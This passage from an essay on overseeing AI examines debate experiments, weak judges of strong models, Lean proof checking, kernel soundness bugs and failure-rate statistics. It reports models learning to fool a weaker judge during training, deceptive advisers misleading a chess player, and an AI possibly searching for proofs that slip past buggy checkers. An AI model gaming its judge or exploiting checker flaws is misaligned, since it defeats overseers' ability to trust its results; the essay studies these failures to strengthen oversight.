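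In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the AIs work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify, instead of competing to persuade the judge. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5%. The method still requires the disagreement to contain a point that the judge can check.

### When both debaters are wrong

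Even a perfect debate would give the judge only the best answer that the AIs' knowledge supports, which may be false. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to learn everything a model knows. They focused on harm that a model foresees but does not mention, and set aside harm that comes from a model's ignorance.

Fogbank illustrates the limit. Two AI debaters who had studied everything its original makers knew could have argued at length about how to make the material without either mentioning the impurity, because the makers do not seem to have noticed that it mattered. If one debater had proposed a purer version, the other might well have agreed that it was an improvement.

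Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the question is too hard to answer. They thought it would be difficult to get debaters to do this neither too often nor too rarely. Judges would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might miss a case in which a debater should have admitted ignorance and the opponent failed to point it out.

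### Experiments with a missing text or fact

In 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so researchers could hardly test debate between systems more capable than the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed instead giving the debaters information the judge lacked, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Many later experiments have used this method.

"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and argued for different digits, taking turns to reveal one pixel at a time to a third program, the judge. When the judge saw six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The figures are not quite comparable, because the judge in a debate chose between two digits instead of ten, but the liar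 could pick whichever wrong digit worked best. Neither side could lie about a pixel, so the judge's evidence was always true.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested judges who had to answer questions about a passage they could not see, with help from debaters who could see it. The judges were more accurate when the debaters were skilled humans than when they were weak AIs. The study also tested consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Judges became less accurate in consultancy as the adviser's skill increased. The judges said consultancies were harder because they could not tell whether the adviser was lying or hiding part of the passage.

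Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges answer questions about passages the judges could not see. Making the debaters more persuasive increased the benefit. But the benefit shrank when the judge could read the passage too, which suggests that some of it came from debaters finding and quoting evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge saw the same text as the debaters. On these, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. One possible reason is that the AI judges had little experience of judging debates.

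*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured how often oversight succeeds as the overseen system gets stronger relative to its overseer. It compared their strength using Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 higher can expect to win about 91% of the points. When the overseen system was rated 400 higher than its overseer, oversight by debate succeeded 51.7% of the time. Debate did better than the three other kinds of oversight in the study, but all four became less successful as the gap grew.

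A newer experiment used human judges and did not hide a text from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and asked them about little-known aspects of ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words.

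Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single AI adviser. The fall could easily be due to chance. The rise was statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement could have come from people giving up a false belief. An accuracy of 57.6% is also still low for deciding what to trust.

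Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts in a vote that gave more weight to confident judges. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. Confident individuals were also right more often. Among people who had read a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% chose correctly overall, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

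Debate helped AI judges less consistently. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs and put them on panels. On panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Goldman's warning about clones seems to apply to judges as well as to experts.

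The specialist knowledge that people in this experiment lacked was mainly knowledge of facts. Someone with a search engine could find out whether supersonic airliners existed without learning a new skill.

### Judges who are worse at the task

Elasky and colleagues came closer to testing a missing skill. Their judges were AI models that could see the whole problem and the proposed answer but were worse at solving such problems than the models they judged. On a set of 120 visual puzzles, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% on its own and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic using the same model, with no assigned side to defend, said whether it agreed and why.

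The experiment compared these debates with consultancies, in which the judge heard only from the model that had proposed the answer. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked much less themselves when they had a critic, and treated its opinion as testimony.

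When debate worked, the critic could give the judge something to check, such as an input on which a program failed or an example that a puzzle answer did not fit. The judge could check the counterexample without having the skill to find it. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single good criticism. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the same would happen in fields where no program can verify the answer.

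Using debate to train a model is harder, because the debaters learn which wrong arguments the judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

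This worked only because the critic had to keep its criticisms short, with limits of up to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also acknowledge word limits can prevent a critic from making a subtle point clearly. This problem is likely to be worst for expertise that is already hard to put into words.

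### Weak chess players with strong advisers

Chess is a good setting for testing whether debate can help a judge who lacks skill. Strong players see things in a position that they struggle to explain to weak ones, and we can use a chess program to check afterwards who was right. *Deception Chess* describes a game from November 2023 in which a weak player, Alex, played against a computer while three much stronger advisers told him what to do. One adviser was honest, and the other two were trying to make him lose.

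Alex won. He found it much easier to judge the suggested moves than to think of good ones, which supports the hope behind debate. But he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser, because that liar had gained his trust by giving mostly good advice. The liar once talked him out of a move by inventing a warning that it might trap his queen, and a chess program later showed that the danger was real. Alex also rejected a move because it looked suspicious, though the honest adviser thought it would lead to an easy win.

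A second game went worse. The player was nearly a beginner, and the advisers were stronger than those in the first game. The advisers could discuss only a move or two ahead before the player lost track, so they fell back on general principles, which made it hard for the honest adviser to show why one plan was better than another. When a liar suggested capturing a piece, the honest adviser called it a terrible blunder, but the player was short of time, made the capture and lost. The player had also misunderstood some of the notation and had not realised that there were two liars. Two games are too few to settle much, but this one shows how a debate can fail when the argument that matters is too deep for the judge to follow.

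*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 102 tournament players in Lebanon. Players chose one of four assessments of a position, saw an adviser's choice and could then change their own. One adviser was an International Master who was right 75% of the time, and the other was a casual player who was right 15%.

The master's advice raised the weaker half of the players from 32.9% correct to 42.5%. They could have gained about 30 points by following it whenever it was likely to help. Even when they knew the adviser was the master, they kept their own answer in 47% of disagreements. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that these players could tell good advice from bad when they did not know which adviser they had. The advisers gave answers without reasons, so the experiment did not test whether arguments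 would have helped. It shows that people with some skill may underuse a better judge's answers.

Nobody seems to have run a large experiment that combines a real gap in skill with a proper debate. *AI debate* contains a small version, a written argument about a chess position for weaker players to judge. A fuller test would give many such debates to players of different strengths and compare their verdicts with a chess engine's. It should include positions where the right move depends on a long calculation and positions where strong players rely mostly on feel, because debate may work well for one kind and badly for the other.

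Chess debaters could also play out the disputed position against each other, so that the judge would only have to recognise checkmate. Irving and colleagues had this in mind when they compared debate to Go. But few real decisions let people play out both options and see which one wins. Mathematics has a different way to avoid relying on the judge's skill. If somebody writes a 1,000-step argument in a suitable language, a computer can check every step.

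## What does a machine-checked proof settle?

A judge who can check only 20 steps of a 1,000-step argument will probably miss a single false one. A computer program can check every step without any intuition for the subject. In 2026 mathematicians relied on such programs to accept AI proofs that nobody had read through, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These are the clearest cases so far of people reliably judging work that no human had managed to do. But the checks establish less than people often suppose.

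### How a proof checker works

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition with a single rule, which says that if the list already contains A and "if A then B", the next line may be B. A computer can check such a list by comparing symbols, without knowing what they mean. Working mathematicians instead write proofs that leave out steps a trained colleague can fill in.

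Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean, a language for writing proofs in full, at Microsoft in 2013. It is now the most popular such language among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its logic is more elaborate than Hilbert's list, but checking works on the same principle. Someone first writes a formal statement of the theorem. A person or an AI then writes the proof, usually with software that fills in routine steps, and Lean turns it into a proof object, a record of every inference. A small program called the kernel checks this record and accepts or rejects it, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof or the software that helped.

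Lean can still accept a proof that doesn't establish its result. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) describes "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of any proof the user has yet to write. A dishonest or careless author could also add an axiom that assumes the result. Users therefore check that a proof contains no "sorry" and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Most proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library with more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. Until recently, adding a hard theorem to such a library took a great deal of work. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 an Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. The model followed a 1995 account of the known proof, according to Xena's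 *FLT* (2026), so people had already supplied the mathematics. For other 2026 results, AI supplied both the mathematics and the formal proof.

### Validity, fidelity and significance

The kernel settles validity, which is whether the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't settle fidelity, which is whether the formal statement expresses what the original question meant, or significance, which is whether the answer matters. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that people conflate the three when they say that a computer has verified a result.

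Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, which gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement. People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally limited a, b and c to whole numbers from 1 to 9, there would be a short proof, and the kernel would rightly accept it.

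Careful experts make subtler mistakes. Kallel and El Louadi describe one from the Kepler project, which Thomas Hales led. The aim was to show that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where the second term shrinks as the ball grows. The same constant c was meant to work for every packing, but the published version let c depend on the packing. The two claims differ only in the order of "there is a c" and "for every packing", and checking a proof with a kernel doesn't show which one the author meant.

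A valid formal proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still true if the formal statement expresses it correctly, but the Lean proof gives little assurance about the written argument. Anyone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof has to check that step separately.

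OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, posted in early December, has a similar gap. The conjecture held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to the ordinary sphere in a stricter, smooth sense. The Lean proof establishes that there is an exception, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof takes a different route from the lead paper. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exceptions, which the Lean proof does not cover.

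### Can a machine check fidelity?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer, writing about computer programs, argued that formal methods can never establish fidelity. He held that a proof relates one formal object to another, so it cannot show that a formal object matches something outside the formal system, such as the behaviour of a physical machine.

Kallel and El Louadi apply the argument to mathematics. Suppose someone wants a machine to check that a formal statement S captures an informal question Q. The machine can compare S only with another formal object, so somebody has to write a formal version of Q, called S′. Then somebody has to check that S′ captures Q, which is the original problem again. Eventually a person has to read a formal statement and judge whether it means the right thing.

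This is correct about proof, but a machine can still supply evidence. It can search for counterexamples like a = b = c = 0, or prove simple consequences that the statement ought to have. Sometimes the main proof is also evidence of fidelity. In 2026 the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If a definition had described the wrong group, the list would probably have been incomplete and the theorem false. This works only when a mistake would make the statement false instead of easier to prove.

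The argument also leaves open whether a human has to make the final judgement. It shows that the last step is a judgement and not a derivation, but an AI can read a statement and give an opinion too. The overseer would then need a reason to trust that opinion, and an AI that misunderstood the question when writing the formal statement may well misunderstand it the same way when checking.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given program will ever stop. This rules out a universal translator, but it doesn't show that anyone will get a particular conjecture wrong. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, although no method works for all of them.

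### The unit distance problem and Connes's conjecture

Kallel and El Louadi test their view on two releases by OpenAI. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had found arrangements with more such pairs than expected, by a factor that grows as a power of n. On the same day, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves, and traced its main ideas to earlier work. Other mathematicians could then read it like any other paper.

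On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, each with a Lean proof. The code contained no missing steps and used only the standard axioms, and OpenAI had set it up so that others could run a second kernel on it. It also put the formal statements in separate files, so that people could read them without the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured the two parts:

| Part of the August release | Size |
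|---|---|
| Proofs | 20.6 MB |
| Statements | 55.6 KB, in 12 files |
| Ratio of proofs to statements | 379 to 1 |
| Theorems stated | 38 |
| Definitions written for the release | 218 |

The statements are short enough to read, but the 218 local definitions make them hard to judge. Many people have already read the definitions in Mathlib, but no one has read a new one, so someone has to compare it with the usual meaning. OpenAI described the release in its records as "agent-reviewed". Humans may also have read the statements, but OpenAI did not record that any specialist had.

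The fourth result was a counterexample to a conjecture that Alain Connes published in 1982. A group is a structure that mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and from any group they can build an object called its von Neumann algebra. Connes conjectured that if a group has two particular properties, no other group has the same algebra. One property, ICC, requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates, which are roughly versions of that element seen from elsewhere in the group. The other, property (T), is a kind of rigidity.

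Within a day, a critique appeared denying that OpenAI's groups were ICC. Its abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing in mid-September, describes tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and proving two obstructions, also in Lean. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, and other readers found an apparent error in its group theory. The institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-written. After four weeks, according to Kallel and El Louadi, no specialist had read the 223-line statement and publicly said what it meant.

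Most of the dispute over ICC seems to be about validity, which Lean had settled, though they treat it as a question of fidelity. They say themselves that the formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. Unless Lean itself is broken, it cannot accept both a proof that certain groups are ICC and a proof that the same groups are not, so the critic's Lean proofs must concern different groups or different definitions. The other definitions did need a specialist to check them. For example, the release defined property (T) using only a restricted range of mathematical spaces, and an expert has to judge whether the restriction matters.

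Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, also disproves the conjecture, using a different counterexample found mainly by AI systems. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou proves in ordinary mathematical prose that the new groups have both properties, and describes OpenAI's groups as having both too. The two constructions share a general idea, so their agreement is not fully independent. Nobody seems to have published a detailed assessment of the critique, but little now supports it.

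Kallel and El Louadi conclude that the May result fared better because five people had digested it. That is probably part of the reason, but another result from August had a similar reception without a team of five. OpenAI's model had proved that non-sofic groups exist. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) recalls explaining the main ideas online a few days later and writing a follow-up paper with Gábor Kun. The proof relied on their earlier work, so Thom had both the know-how and a reason to read it. The formal statement also needed just three local definitions, compared with 22 for Connes's conjecture.

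### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. It withdrew three because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, which is some evidence that the code catches the kind of mistake that readers and AI reviewers miss.

Published counts of the formal proofs differ. According to the Xena post, about 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with some Lean code, but the post also gives a figure of 290 theorems. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) attributes a figure of 162 machine-verified papers to OpenAI. The counts probably measure different things, since Lean code may cover a whole paper or only one lemma. For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code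 proves only a corollary.

Readers who see a paper and a Lean file side by side may assume that the code covers the paper's main result, but OpenAI had not said that it always did. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet made the necessary comparisons, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

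The code runs to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Two of those files contain the whole claim, as *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, makes easy to see. The rest is proof. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis. They relied on four checks:

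- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent kernel checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

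Nobody had to understand the new ideas or trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic to accept the result. Unlike with Connes's conjecture, people had settled whether the formal statement was faithful before the proof existed, without knowing who would prove the hypothesis or how. An author who writes both the statement and the proof can, even by accident, choose a statement that suits the proof.

Some famous problems are harder to state. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture that needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. Someone will have to check those lines before a proof of the formal statement can settle the conjecture.

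### The audit bottleneck

Kallel and El Louadi describe the shortage of readers with two limits. In a given month,

certified claims ≤ B / g

audited claims ≤ H / a

where B is the budget for generating proofs, g is the cost of each certified claim, H is the number of hours that qualified experts have to spare, and a is the number of hours an audit of fidelity takes. AI is driving g down, but it does not create more experts in von Neumann algebras.

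Suppose that a developer spends $100,000 a month at $2,000 per claim, and that five specialists can each spare eight hours a month for audits that take 20 hours each. The developer certifies 50 claims a month and the specialists audit two. After a year, the specialists have audited 24 of the 600 certified claims, or 4%. If cheaper proofs halve the cost per claim, the developer certifies 1,200 claims in a year but the specialists still audit only 24, so the chance that someone has checked what a given claim means falls to 2%.

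The $2,000 figure is close to the upper limit OpenAI reported for the computing cost of each August result. OpenAI did not report how many problems its model tried and failed to solve, and g should include the failures. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, each certified claim costs $20,000 and the developer produces five a month, which is still more than the specialists can audit.

The weak point in this picture is the assumption that a stays roughly constant. If the developer used library definitions and the audits took five hours instead of 20, the same specialists could do 96 a year. A library definition needs only one careful audit, which then serves every theorem that uses it. The Riemann statement needed hardly any new human judgement because number theorists had already done the work. The experts can also postpone auditing claims that nobody intends to use. The bottleneck is therefore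 worst in fields whose basic definitions are missing from the library, which are likely to include the newest fields.

Terence Tao and others have started to organise this work. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a registry of Lean-verified mathematics and listed what a reader otherwise has to check: that the proof compiles, that it contains no cheats such as added axioms, and that the formal statement matches the informal one. Kallel and El Louadi propose that journals name and credit whoever checks the match. This would help, because a specialist who spends days checking somebody else's definitions now gets little for it.

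### Bugs in the checker

All of this assumes that the kernel works. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains why. When the kernel processes certain nested definitions, it builds a helper definition. Some parts of the original could be missing from the helper, so the kernel never checked them. A user could put nonsense in one of those parts and get the kernel to accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

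On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, then added tests for the bug and hardened other parts of the kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes, which the developers also fixed. Tao called this period the "summer of Lean soundness bugs", according to DeMillo and Lipton.

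More worryingly, a second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the false proof. According to de Moura, nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel had skipped, but an unrelated bug, fixed a week earlier, made the old version accept the nonsense that the proof had put there. DeMillo and Lipton instead blame blind spots that the two programs shared, but de Moura's account is more detailed and contradicts theirs. Nanoda also caught all the other kernel mistakes that Selsam found.

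Two unrelated bugs would rarely let the same accidental error through. If each checker missed one bad proof in 1,000 and their misses were independent, both would miss about one in a million. But this calculation does not apply to an AI that keeps trying until both checkers accept its proof, because it is searching for the rare bad proof that both miss. Kumar thought the coincidence was accidental, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Overseers who rely on checkers should keep them up to date, use several different ones, and avoid training a model against the ones they use to audit it.

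The checks on the Riemann proof applied these lessons. The communities ran the kernels on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute malicious code. Two of the kernels came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Another advantage of a stored proof over a human referee's opinion is that when someone finds a bug in a kernel, anyone can run the proof through the corrected version.

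### Does a proof need readers?

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it in other work, and they find mistakes along the way. Proofs that computer programs are correct are long and tedious, so nobody would do any of this with them. The three therefore thought such proofs could not earn the same trust.

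DeMillo and Lipton restated the argument after OpenAI's October release, which they call industrial pollution. First, they doubt that a formal definition can replace the arguments through which mathematicians work out what a theorem is about. In Euler's formula for solid shapes with flat faces, for example, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2, but the total is 0 for a shape like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians argued for a century before they worked out which shapes the formula was about. Second, a proof checker is software running on other software, so trusting it means trusting a long chain of programs. Third, even if the chain is sound, they see almost no use in a proof that nobody can read, because it conveys a single bit of information, verified or not.

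The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) take a more moderate position in *After Math*. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can share and reuse. They accept that a Lean proof makes a result certain, and that intelligible arguments without full proofs have slowed mathematicians down because nobody knows what is safe to build on. In their view, a solution needs both kinds of proof, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result so far provides an answer but not a solution. After Alpöge's announcement, they added in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a traditional proof lets people check a theorem without taking anyone's word for it.

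In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) connects understanding with usefulness, arguing that people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know. This matters for fidelity, because someone who does not understand a subject may ask for, and get, a proof of the wrong thing.

These objections explain what mathematicians want from their work better than they justify doubting a result. An overseer deciding whether to accept a theorem may need only the yes-or-no answer that DeMillo and Lipton disdain. The Riemann proof also went through a social process, though a different one from the process of 1979. People had argued over the definitions for years. Others attacked the kernels, wrote new ones and compared results. They examined the statement and the checker, which are small enough to study, instead of the 17 million lines of proof.

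### The case from mathematicians who use it

Ordinary proofs are less secure than they look. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say they often have gaps and small mistakes. Hales turned to formal checking for the Kepler conjecture because the written proof was very hard to check. He most values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization".

AI makes the problem worse. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes AI proofs in which an extra assumption slips in, or a theorem is used where it doesn't apply, surrounded by sensible mathematics. Finding such mistakes takes expertise. Idrissi asks two or three other models to look for errors, but does not count their agreement as confirmation, because models make related mistakes. A kernel rejects a step that lacks a required assumption, however persuasive the surrounding text is.

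Formal checking also lets people divide work they could not otherwise trust to strangers. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes splitting a problem into small pieces, solving them separately and combining the results, with confidence that each piece is correct. A contributor can be a professor, a student or an AI, since the kernel applies the same rules to all. Each contributor needs only the exact statements of the pieces their own depends on, whereas colleagues in the nuclear weapons laboratories had to rely on one another's judgement.

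Individual mathematicians can now use machine-checked proof on their own papers. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor uses Lean to improve research as well as to confirm it. Taylor writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow the same steps. Buzzard introduced the post by saying that he would not have believed it in 2024.

Idrissi also rejects the idea that a proof is worthless until it enlightens someone. Knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable, even if the proof is long and ugly and leaves work to do. Mathematicians then know which way to look for a better explanation, and they don't spend years trying to prove the opposite.

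Supporters of formal checking disagree about how fast to go. Jared Lichtman's Mathematics Autoformalization Project aims to turn all known mathematics into code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support that goal in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* but fear that a rushed effort would do lasting damage. Their caution seems justified, because proofs are now easy to replace, but correcting a poor definition would be hard once thousands of later theorems used it.

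### What people can formalise outside mathematics

The same method works for software. A programmer writes a specification, and a person or an AI proves that the program meets it for every possible input. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof language, and its makers promote it for this purpose. But the specification raises the problem of fidelity again. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

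Anyone who sees a sorting program return an empty list will notice the mistake, but a security specification may lack a requirement that only an attacker would think of. Kallel and El Louadi point out that one of the August theorems concerns the difficulty of a problem that underlies new forms of encryption. The theorem's statement relies on 40 local definitions, including its own definitions of a computer and of the class NP. They advise organisations to have named specialists review such definitions before relying on the certificate.

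Chip designs suit formal proof for a similar reason. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so nobody could test them all, but a proof can cover every one. The proof applies only to the design, though, and a finished chip may still overheat or contain a manufacturing defect. This is the gap between program and machine that Fetzer had in mind.

A formal description fits an object much less closely when nobody designed the object to follow it. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, while real water consists of molecules. A proof that the equations break down would be a discovery about the equations, not evidence that water in a pipe will ever reach infinite speed. Likewise, someone who knows a sapphire crystal's quality factor can prove how fast its vibration dies away, but measuring the quality factor requires a vacuum chamber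 and a well-greased thread to hang the crystal from.

An AI that designed a new way to run a power grid could prove that its method keeps the grid stable under every condition in a model of the grid. The proof would rule out a whole class of mistakes, but it would not reveal a condition the model left out. Similarly, a formal model of Fogbank written by its makers would have left out the impurity. To find out whether the grid behaves like the model, engineers have to run the grid and measure what happens.

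## When are good test results enough?

If engineers use an AI's new method to run a power grid for a year without a blackout, they have some evidence that the method works, even if none of them can explain why. People have long relied on such evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists found out how it relieves pain. But a good record covers only past cases, so an overseer still has to decide whether to trust the method in new ones.

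### The case for trusting what works

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Someone with good eyesight can know there is a tree outside without knowing any optics. Alvin Goldman developed the best-known version of this view and also studied how novices choose between experts.

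Juan Durán and Nico Formanek apply the idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). A large simulation performs far more steps than anyone could follow, so nobody can justify its results by checking every step. Durán and Formanek argue that people can still gain knowledge from the results if the simulation is reliable. They name four grounds for thinking it is: its builders have checked that it solves its equations correctly and agrees with measurements, its results hardly change when the builders vary their assumptions, earlier simulations of the same kind have a good record, and experts vouch for the way the builders set this one up.

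*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the argument to machine learning. Durán thinks a reliable algorithm justifies its output even if nobody can show how the algorithm's inner workings produced it, which is how people often try to justify an output.

The TEA laser supports this view, because it worked even though its builders did not fully understand it. An overseer who insisted on a sound explanation would have rejected it, and might have accepted a worse laser whose builder explained it more convincingly.

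Reliabilism explains what would justify trust in a system, but an overseer still has to find out whether the system is reliable. When no human has the skill, no expert can vouch for it. There may also be no earlier systems with a track record and no equations to check. The overseer then depends mostly on comparing the system's outputs with what happens.

### How many clean trials does it take?

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials can ask how high p could be before such a run would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, the limit is where

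(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been at least 95%.

A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials. For many AI tasks, a computer can run that many overnight. But halving the acceptable failure rate doubles the number of trials needed. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, the tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

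Running 10,000 copies at once shortens the wait to about 34 years. But developers often replace an AI model within months, and the count restarts with each new version because the changes may have introduced new faults. In three months, 10,000 copies running day and night accumulate about 22 million hours, enough to show a rate below one failure in 7 million hours.

A single failure in n trials also weakens the claim, raising the 95% limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Programmers normally fix the fault that caused the failure, but the repaired program is a new one, so the earlier clean trials are only indirect evidence about it.

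### Software that must almost never fail

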